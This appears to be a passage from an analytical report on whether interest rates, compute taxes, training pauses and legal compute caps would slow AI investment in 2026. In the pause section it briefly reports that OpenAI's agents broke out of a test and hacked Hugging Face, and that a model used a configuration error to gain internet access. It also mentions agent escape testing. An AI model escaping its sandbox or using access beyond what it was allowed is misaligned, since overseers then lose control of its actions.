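The Federal Reserve also controls only part of what companies pay to borrow. Long-term rates depend more on growth, inflation and the demand for loans, according to economists interviewed in Rugaber (2026), *Federal Reserve rate hike reflects new world of sticky inflation*. Technology companies that borrow for data centers add to that demand, as does the federal government. Their borrowing therefore makes the buildout more expensive to finance, and long-term rates could rise further without the Fed acting.

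Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in October that he doubted AI investment was immune to higher rates. He pointed out that borrowing costs had jumped for some riskier companies since the September increase, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Fed's AI Puzzle*. Hyperscalers barely changed their spending plans that month, but this is weak evidence against his view because they had already committed most of their 2026 spending.

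Raising interest rates enough to slow AI investment would do a lot of damage elsewhere in the economy. The Business Times' *Fed sees AI boom adding to inflation headache* reports that economists worry small businesses and households that depend on credit will suffer most. Jonathan Pingle, an economist at UBS, told the Hindustan Times that the Federal Reserve almost needs two interest rates, one for the AI boom and one for everything else. A tax on compute would come closer to that separation because it would not raise borrowing costs for home buyers.

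### Proposals to tax compute

Two Democratic senators proposed new taxes on data centers in the summer of 2026. Neither proposal would tax chips or operations directly. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson describe the proposals in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes the taxes.

Mark Warner's bill would end full expensing for data centers that devote at least 20% of their use to AI, unless they have a high environmental rating. Lautz and colleagues estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the US economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. The revenue would come early and turn slightly negative from 2034, because the bill would only delay companies' deductions.

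Their revenue estimate may be far too low. In their central scenario, the bill covers $65 billion of investment in 2027. Their assumptions imply that US data centers would buy only about $144 billion of eligible equipment that year. Goldman Sachs economists put US AI investment at just under $600 billion in 2026. If the bill covered $400 billion of hardware, about two-thirds of the Goldman figure, it would raise about $42 billion in the first year instead of $6.9 billion, assuming the same ratio of revenue to investment. The cost per dollar invested would still be small, about 3% of the user cost of the hardware.

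Ron Wyden's plan would also end expensing for new data centers and tax their operators' gross receipts (revenue before expenses). He has not set a rate but suggests a "low single digits" percentage. Lautz and colleagues object that such a tax can take a large share of profit. At 4%, it would take 40% of the profit of an operator that earns 10 cents on each dollar of revenue, and twice the profit of one that earns 2 cents. This is a serious problem for a company with thin margins, such as one renting out buildings in a competitive market. An operator with scarce GPUs might pass most of the tax on to customers through higher rents.

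A direct tax on chips and servers could be much larger. At an elasticity of 1, halving investment would require doubling the yearly cost of a data center, which would take a tax of about 125% of the hardware's price. At an elasticity of 2, a tax of about 52% would halve investment. Both figures assume that chipmakers do not lower their prices in response.

The choice of what to tax would also affect which chips companies buy. A tax on the price of chips would encourage them to buy cheaper ones, and a tax on electricity would encourage them to buy more energy-efficient ones. A tax on operations per second would come closest to taxing compute itself, but it would discourage companies from replacing old chips with better ones.

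Any of these taxes would lose some of its effect if companies built abroad. Lautz and colleagues note that neither senator's proposal covers data centers outside the United States. A shortage of power abroad would limit relocation at first, but even a small tax might still move individual projects.

### Is demand too strong for cost to matter?

Many investors think AI companies expect such large returns that they will ignore moderate increases in cost. Mint's *Yes, the Fed can kill the AI boom* quotes the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who suggested that winning the race to superintelligence could have "a near infinite ROI" (return on investment). William English, a former Federal Reserve economist, told the Hindustan Times that if the first company to succeed takes most of the market, being late costs more than borrowing at a higher rate.

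In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt data center brings in nearly $2.4 billion a year at full capacity, and at Epoch AI's prices it costs about $0.85 billion a year to own. Doubling the price of electricity would add about $60 million, which would hardly affect the decision to build.

But investment depends on the least promising projects as well as the average one. A company that has already planned ten data centers may doubt that an eleventh will find enough customers, and a 5% cost increase could decide whether it builds it. Returns are also uncertain, and if companies expect slower revenue growth, more of their projects will be close enough to breaking even for cost to matter.

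Companies that rely on debt are much more exposed to interest rates. CoreWeave's bond yield rose from 9.7% in June 2026 to 15% in October. For a company that financed all its servers at those rates, with the same 20% yearly loss of value, the user cost would rise by 18%. Its investment would fall by 15% at an elasticity of 1 and by 28% at an elasticity of 2. The true response could be stronger, since Zwick and Mahon found that companies with little cash responded to bonus depreciation about 2.6 times as strongly as companies with a lot of cash. But UBS attributes only about 8% of AI capex to neoclouds, so a 28% fall in their spending would reduce the total by about 2%.

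Mint's article, from a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter, argues that higher interest rates could do more damage than this arithmetic implies. When the central bank raises rates, investors who buy risky assets with borrowed money have less to spend, and they stop buying new shares, high-yield bonds and private loans. Companies can then find themselves unable to raise money at all, whatever return they expect. The article compares the present with 2000, when internet entrepreneurs also dismissed higher rates shortly before their companies' share prices collapsed. Many of those companies had little revenue, which may also have contributed to the collapse. Today's hyperscalers are far more profitable, but some of their largest customers, such as OpenAI, depend on investors much as the internet companies did. Hyperscalers could therefore lose orders even while they can still borrow cheaply.

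## Whether spending responds to pauses in AI development

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their AI training in 2026, and the largest buyers of compute did not cut their spending plans in response. But the pauses lasted only weeks and both companies kept serving customers, so the pauses are weak evidence of what a long or compulsory one would do. Such a pause could sharply reduce investment if companies came to expect demand for AI to grow more slowly. If companies kept buying chips anyway, they could use the extra compute to catch up once the pause ended.

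### Why chips keep selling when training stops

AI developers use the same kinds of chips to train models, run them for customers and conduct experiments, so chips that one training run no longer needs can be used for other work. Fortune (2026) reported in August that when OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, its other research and its work on customer products continued. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's experiments per researcher were at a record high in mid-August, while its largest planned training run was on hold.

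Safety work also uses compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used to monitor its models at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes running large numbers of AI agents to test whether they could escape the company's research environment. A pause to improve safety can therefore replace some of the demand for compute that it removes.

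Even the largest training runs need only a small part of the compute that companies buy. OpenAI's largest run at the time, for GPT-6 Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the prices Lee and Greenbaum assume, 100,000 GPUs with their servers, buildings and power supply would cost about $13.5 billion. The four largest hyperscalers spent that much every six days in the third quarter of 2026. If a run of that size stopped for good and nobody else wanted the chips, the loss would equal about 2% of the four companies' expected spending for the year. Developers also need compute for smaller runs and experiments, so a pause that stopped all research would affect spending more.

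Companies have already committed to much of their coming spending, and a short pause gives them little reason to cancel the orders they still can. In Epoch AI's cost model, a server costs about 24 cents a year for each dollar of its price, so leaving it idle for six weeks wastes less than 3 cents per dollar. If canceling an order and rejoining the queue for scarce chips cost 10% of the price, canceling would save money only when a company expected the chips to stay idle for more than five months.

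### Calls to slow down

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced that it had complied. The four hyperscalers' capex rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2024. In Vanguard's series, capex had fallen by 3% in 2023, but the letter probably didn't cause this. Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic is a better explanation.

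The institute published another statement in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 hyperscaler capex still rose 13%, from $465 billion before the companies reported their results that autumn to $527 billion by December. The statement did not prevent this rise, though it may have had some influence that nobody could detect.

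The appeals of 2026 had more weight because AI company leaders supported them. On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A separate appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, has the same goal. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

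None of this committed anyone to buying fewer chips. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic only to admitting independent evaluators, and said limits on the pace of progress would need coordination between companies and help from governments. The part of his plan that would directly restrict compute aims to keep advanced chips and the tools to make them out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk announced no changes at his companies. The day after the essay appeared, he said he was "highly confident" that SpaceX would launch AI servers into space in 2027.

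### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In the pretraining stage, a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. In the reinforcement learning stage, it practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
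| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 or later |

OpenAI's summer pause came after its agents broke out of a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then approved each kind of work separately. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the largest run had restarted but that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The company released Astra two days later.

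The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also stopped using these models internally, which may have freed more of its chips. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use both resumed on October 1.

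Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, and later delayed pretraining, a more expensive stage of training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended), and that it will wait longer if the improvements fall short. Smaller research projects are continuing, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay.

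People outside Anthropic cannot easily check this account. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see training begin. However, the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on October 26, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders do not know exactly when Anthropic decided on it, which makes any effect on spending harder to find.

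Both companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9. Customers who wanted more AI services in those months had no reason to buy less just because the next model's training would not start until January.

### Spending plans before and after the pauses

The four largest hyperscalers' combined spending guidance for 2026 barely changed, from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October. Between the July and October reports, OpenAI announced its summer pause, Amodei published his first essay, and OpenAI paused again in September. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, and it did so because of the late deliveries described earlier.

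This is weak evidence about the effect of the pauses, because by October the four companies had already spent more than $515 billion of the year's total. Plans for 2027 are a better test, and in October they were still for higher spending. Fitzgerald's forecast of a trillion dollars for that year did assume no "serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Alphabet's purchase commitments also grew by $113 billion in the third quarter. It may have signed many of these contracts before Amodei's essay, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a general cutback in buying compute.

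The hyperscalers are also not the companies that paused, so a more direct test would be whether OpenAI or Anthropic signed, cut or delayed compute contracts around these dates. In its posts about its summer pause, OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but mentions no change to its compute orders. A company might not announce such a change in a post about safety, so the omission is only weak evidence that the orders stayed the same.

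Anthropic's and OpenAI's access to money gives indirect, mixed evidence. In September, Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19, after telling investors in its prospectus about the delay. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 2.7 gigawatts of data centers, although the company has other expenses. OpenAI, by contrast, said in September that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Altman cited the need to focus on safety, according to Mint's *US market crash*. If that decision leaves OpenAI short of money, it could reduce the company's compute purchases more than either of its training pauses did.

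### How share prices reacted

Share prices can reflect a change in expected spending long before companies report it. On September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia fell 3.4% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chip companies fell 5.9%, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. The S&P 500 lost only 0.5%. Shares in neoclouds also dropped sharply, and the research firm Bernstein considered CoreWeave the company most exposed to a slowdown in training, according to Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown*. But two months later, CoreWeave raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast.

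Shares in some of the companies that buy the chips rose that morning, with gains of almost 2% for Alphabet, 1.6% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Meta (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). This is what one would expect if investors thought a slowdown might reduce chip purchases, because the hyperscalers would keep the unspent money.

At the same time, however, the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5%, oil prices rose, and investors saw about a 92% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. These changes hurt companies that depend on borrowing, including some of Nvidia's customers. Stock in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%. OpenAI's decision not to sell shares that year is at least as likely a cause as Amodei's essay, since *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported both on the same day.

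Even if the essay caused Nvidia's entire fall, investors did not expect a large cut in spending. If a serious slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, a 3.4% fall would mean that investors thought the slowdown had become about 7 percentage points more likely.

Other news moved AI shares more that autumn. The October figures below come from *Red hot CPI report fuels AI rout*, by Mikolajczak, Kumar R and Chauhan. The November figures were recorded during trading and come from The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

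| Date | Main news | Share price changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Amodei's essay, higher oil prices and bond yields | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD −4.4% |
| October 14 | High US inflation | CoreWeave −16%, Nebius −11%, Oracle −9% |
| November 5 | Democratic victory in the midterm elections | Nvidia −9%, AMD −15%, CoreWeave −12% |

In November, investors feared that states would stop data center construction, which would affect chip sales more directly than a pause in training would. But investors were also worried about neoclouds' debts, so the table can't isolate the effect of policy.

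Amodei's second essay, on November 30, is an even poorer test. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning, but its prospectus had already revealed the delay, and index funds had to buy the shares that day. Shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell because Amodei had written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

### Would a longer pause reduce investment?

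Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thinks spending would fall if AI stopped improving quickly. He told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would then "stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their profits could keep rising while they spent less, just as Amazon's cash flow rose after it cut back on warehouses.

A simple formula shows how investment can fall sharply while demand is still growing:

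investment = (*g* + *d*) × *K*

Each year, companies buy compute to expand their stock and to replace part of what they already have. If they want 60% growth and must replace 20%, they invest 80% of the value of their existing compute. If slower progress reduces the growth they want to 30%, they invest 50% of that value, which is 38% less. If they want no growth, they invest only the 20% needed for replacement, which is 75% less than with 60% growth. Buildings last longer than chips, so the real numbers would differ, but companies would still cut spending on growth before spending on replacement.

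A pause in training would have this effect only if it reduced the growth of demand. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis expects no "material slowdown", because existing models could continue to serve customers. Companies were also short of compute in late 2026, and Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. But Amazon probably assumes that its customers will have better models by then. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A developer that relies on investors' money could also lose funding before it lost any customers. Brookhart is therefore probably right about a pause of a few months, but Luria's argument becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts.

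Companies would also have to believe that the pause will last. New data centers take about two years to affect the supply of compute, so a company deciding what to build in 2027 cares mostly about demand in 2029. Luria himself doubted in September that developers were slowing down, because they had not agreed to stop training. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Developers could still sell access to the model during the wait, so it would threaten little revenue. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of unsafe models. If they blocked releases indefinitely, companies would have a much stronger reason to cut orders.

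Finally, the pause would have to cover enough developers. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. He also notes that China isn't slowing down, and Z.AI, one of its leading AI developers, raised $5 billion on the same weekend that Amodei published his first essay. If rivals bought the chips that a pausing company gave up, total investment would hardly change. A compulsory pause for every American developer would prevent some of these purchases, but not those by developers abroad.

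The 2026 pauses met none of these conditions. They fit both Luria's view and Brookhart's, since neither analyst would expect a two-week interruption to change what companies build.

### Could unused compute speed up later progress?

Some critics of pauses fear that companies would keep buying compute during a pause. When it ended, developers could start much larger training runs than before, and AI would improve in a sudden jump instead of gradually. AI researchers call this a compute overhang. It would make a pause less useful for slowing AI and possibly more dangerous, because safety researchers would have fewer chances to study models of intermediate ability.

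This argument conflicts with Luria's. If a pause makes companies stop building data centers, little extra compute accumulates; if they keep buying because they expect the pause to end, the overhang grows. A pause could have some of both effects, but the more it reduces investment, the smaller the later jump will be.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much progress developers could recover. When compute grows steadily, the share of progress that comes from more training compute, not from better algorithms, is

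1 / (1 + *λ*/*β*) = 1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

where *λ*/*β* is again how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of compute. Suppose a pause stops all training and experiments for a year, but companies buy as much compute as they would have otherwise. After the pause, the first full-sized training run would make up about half of the lost progress. Developers would be about six months behind instead of twelve, and would then catch up further, because the model assumes that improvements are easier to find when developers have made fewer of them.

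The result depends on what the pause covers. If developers continued their experiments, as OpenAI did in August, they could recover nearly all of the progress with the first large run. If they bought no new compute during the year, they would have no overhang. The jump would also be smaller if gains level off in the largest models. The estimate is uncertain because nobody has tested the model against an interruption in compute growth.

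When a pause ends, developers might not be able to use all their new compute for training. During the pause, they would probably rent out the chips or use them to serve customers. Moving those chips to a training run would mean giving up revenue and perhaps breaking contracts. A very large run also takes months, and engineers would have to solve problems that had not appeared in smaller runs. A developer with idle chips and a prepared team would face fewer of these obstacles.

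The 2026 pauses were too short to create much of an overhang. If a developer's compute grows by 116% a year, as in the earlier example of 60% more spending and cheaper chips, it grows by about 3% in two weeks and 9% in six. Over a two-year pause it would grow nearly fivefold, if the developer could still raise the money.

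## Legal caps on compute, national and international

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much AI compute someone may own, build or use. No country had capped its total AI compute by December 2026, but two detailed proposals exist. A bill in the US Congress would stop the construction of AI data centers nationwide. It could reduce investment more than any other measure proposed in the United States, but President Trump would almost certainly veto it. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns AI could cause human extinction, would instead limit the size of training runs and leave companies free to buy chips. Governments could probably enforce a worldwide cap on investment even if some chips escaped it. Getting the United States and China to agree on one would be harder, and neither government has said that their 2026 talks covered how much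 compute each may have.

### The moratorium bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

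The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site whose operator develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever the site's size. It also covers data centers above 20 megawatts, even those that run no AI, if they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling. Neighboring sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not avoid the moratorium by splitting a project into smaller buildings. The Dutch limit on hyperscale sites may allow such splitting.

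Once the federal bill became law, construction could not "commence or proceed." State pauses mostly stop new permits, but the federal bill would also stop projects that already have all their permits, including the 58 gigawatts that developers had under construction in November.

The bill also bans "upgrading" existing AI data centers but does not define the word. If replacing old chips with better ones counts as an upgrade, the ban would stop most purchases of AI chips in the United States. If it doesn't, companies could keep buying chips for the 65 gigawatts of data centers they already operate. Filling a fifth of that capacity with new chips each year would cost about $260 billion at Epoch AI's prices, compared with US AI investment of just under $600 billion in 2026. The $260 billion is an upper limit, because many older buildings lack the power and cooling for AI servers, and adding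 liquid cooling would clearly be an upgrade.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's gains with workers, and protect electricity customers, the environment and local communities. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. If Congress could not agree on AI regulation, the moratorium would stay in place.

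Enforcement is the bill's weakest part. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and withhold later permits from violators, but the bill sets no fine for building despite the ban. The government would probably have to ask a court to stop a developer who ignored it.

To keep data centers from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips and servers for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all the conditions, so the ban would at first apply to the whole world. Whether it covered chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan would depend on how far the Commerce Department extended US jurisdiction over foreign products, as it already does for sales to China. If the department extended it fully, this one law would cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, though Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could still sell to anyone.

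### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. A predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

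The treaty would measure a training run by the number of calculations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would not need approval.

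To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small companies but few individuals. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable.

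| | US moratorium bill | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone building AI data centers in the United States, and exporters of chips | The United States, China and every country that joins |
| What is limited | Construction, upgrades and exports | Size of training runs, location of chips, some AI research |
| Threshold | AI "at scale", or 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled servers | 10^24 FLOP per run, 16 H100s per unregistered cluster |
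| Duration | Until Congress passes safeguards and ends the ban | Until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades |
| Enforcement | Subpoenas, inspections, denial of permits | Inspections, sanctions and, if those fail, other action to disrupt a project |

### Limits on use and limits on buying

The congressional bill limits what companies may build, while the treaty mostly limits how they may use their chips. Amodei's November 2026 proposal to let regulators block unsafe training would also limit use. Companies under such limits can still legally buy as much compute as they like, so investment falls only if they no longer find it worth buying.

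The treaty's training limit is so low that this would probably happen to some extent. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were as fast as an H100 and ran at a typical 40% of its top speed during training, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Companies would have little reason to build training clusters of that size, though they could use the chips to serve customers. Demand for existing models could keep growing for years, but developers could not offer better general-purpose models to attract new customers. Companies would then buy much less compute, as they would during a long pause in development.

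The treaty also contains a power over chip purchases. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within a country, and a technical body would have to approve each transfer. The United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so the draft appears to let China block a delivery of chips to a data center in Texas, and the United States block one to Alibaba.

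A direct cap on chip production would slow investment more predictably. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 100 units, companies want it to grow by 60% a year, and a fifth of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Companies then buy 80 units in the first year, 60 to expand the stock and 20 to replace what was lost. If governments froze production at 80 units a year, the stock would grow as follows.

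| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a cap | 160 | 256 | 410 | No limit |
| Production frozen at 80 units | 160 | 208 | 246 | 400 |

The stock would grow by 60% in the first year, 30% in the second and 18% in the third, and would eventually level off at four times its starting size. Spending might fall less than these figures suggest, because buyers competing for a fixed number of chips would bid up the price.

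An international cap on compute would work if large amounts of compute are easy to detect, a few companies control the supply, their governments can agree on a limit and verify that others keep to it, and little compute escapes the cap.

### Finding the chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms, partly because it is easier to detect. Large data centers draw a lot of power and are visible from space. Cleanview and Epoch AI already use satellite images and permits to track those in the United States, without help from an intelligence agency.

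Smaller sites are much harder to find. The time a cluster needs for a training run is

time = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*)

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the speed of each (about 989 trillion operations per second for an H100) and *u* is the share of that speed the chips achieve. The table shows how long a run of 10^24 FLOP takes at 40%.

| H100s | Time |
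|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 46,000 | 15 hours |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could therefore break the treaty's limit in a month. Even if each GPU drew 3.6 kilowatts, as Lee and Greenbaum assume for a newer model, the cluster would draw less than 4 megawatts, and its owner could put it in an ordinary office or factory. Hidden clusters are a serious problem because smugglers have already got an unknown number of chips past US export controls.

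Scher and colleagues reply that governments would combine many methods, including checking sales records and power consumption, spying, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They think large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but could appear as governments recognize AI's value. Their reply is convincing for sites with tens of thousands of chips and much less so for sites with a thousand.

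Inspections that miss a small share of chips are good enough for a cap meant to slow investment. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies had access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026. If inspectors missed 1% of them, those 46,000 could complete a forbidden training run in 15 hours, which might defeat a treaty against superintelligence. But a cap on total compute would still cover the other 99%.

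### Few suppliers, but not forever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues also pointed out that few companies make advanced chips. TSMC produces nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only ASML makes. The five largest US companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government could register most of the existing stock by dealing with five owners.

New suppliers could weaken a cap over time. Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's, but the Institute for Progress's highest estimate for 2026 is the equivalent of 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, enough for a training run larger than Astra's. A cap that China did not join would also give Huawei new customers, because buyers who could no longer get American chips would look for other suppliers.

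If China joined, the same limit would apply to its factories, and Huawei's growth would matter less. Any other country that wanted to start making advanced chips would need machines and skills that take many years to develop. Scher and colleagues accept that supply bottlenecks will ease eventually, which is one reason they want an agreement soon.

Taiwan would be especially difficult to include in a treaty because China does not recognize it as a state and would object to its signing as one. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

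### Would the United States and China agree?

Rival countries have agreed to arms limits below what they already owned. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads.

The strongest reason to doubt an agreement on compute is that the United States would give up an advantage it values. American companies have about 16 times as much compute for training AI as Chinese ones, and an equal limit on training runs would make most of that lead useless, as Scher and colleagues concede. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, raised the same objection to the US bill for a moratorium on AI data centers, refusing to "help hand the lead in AI to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers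 push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

Scher and colleagues answer that a lead is worthless if superintelligence kills everyone, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade both governments. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A government that shares their fear therefore has reason to want a joint limit, but one that thinks the danger is small has reason to keep its lead, and they say neither government was worried enough in 2025. This disagreement is about the size of the danger, so facts about verification or chip supply would not settle it.

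Governments could also agree to a proportional cap, for example by limiting each country's growth to the same percentage. This would preserve the American lead, so it should appeal more to Washington and less to Beijing, which would have to accept a large and permanent disadvantage.

### Checking that others comply

A cap on training is harder to verify than a cap on chip ownership. Inspectors need to count chips and check that none have left or arrived to verify an ownership cap, but for a training cap they also need to know what the chips are doing.

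Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, and want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips later. Those mechanisms do not yet work well enough. The inspectors would have to tell training apart from inference, which is difficult because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and learning from the results. They could also see valuable secrets, since a developer would have to show its code and data to an international body for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, under rules against copying them. American and Chinese companies would both be reluctant to let the other country's inspectors into their data centers at all.

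Arms control offers some reassurance that a cap could be verified. START led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. But a chip, unlike a missile or a poison gas factory, can change its purpose from one hour to the next. A cap on ownership or production avoids most of this problem, and verifying it would also reveal fewer secrets.

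### Better algorithms and other ways around a cap

Developers can get better AI from the same chips by improving their algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After *n* years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^24 / 3^*n*. It would fall below 10^22 after

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Anyone could then train it without telling an inspector, in about a week on 16 H100s running at full speed. A single invention can also speed up the fall in the number of operations needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced that number by a factor of about seven, which would otherwise have taken around two years of gradual progress.

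The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI models, few enough that governments could monitor them through interviews and whistleblowers. They call the research restriction regrettable, and it may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because ideas are easier to hide than data centers.

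Better algorithms matter less for a cap on investment. A company that needs fewer operations for the same model is still legally barred from buying more chips than the cap allows. AI progress could therefore continue without investment growing. More efficient algorithms would also make each chip more useful, which would give companies more reason to cheat.

Countries that did not join could attract some of the restricted investment. Both proposals would deny them chips, which would work as long as few countries can make their own. Scher and colleagues expect the next-largest AI developers outside the United States and China to need a couple of years to catch up with the leaders, so even a two-country cap would slow total investment for a while.

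### Nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues name four countries that acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, and North Korea, which withdrew. Experts generally credit the treaty with reducing the number of countries that acquired nuclear weapons, though nobody can observe how many would have done so without it.

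The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and it set no ceiling on their stockpiles. A compute cap that slowed AI investment would instead have to bind the leaders most, as START did. But the superpowers signed START as the Cold War was ending and both wanted fewer warheads, while companies in the countries leading in AI now want far more chips than they can get. Enriched uranium also has few legitimate buyers, while millions of businesses use AI.

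The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is closer in one way, because it limited commercial products that a few large manufacturers made. Member countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and they restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The United States put its obligations into the Clean Air Act, which made them binding on American companies. A compute treaty would need similar domestic laws.

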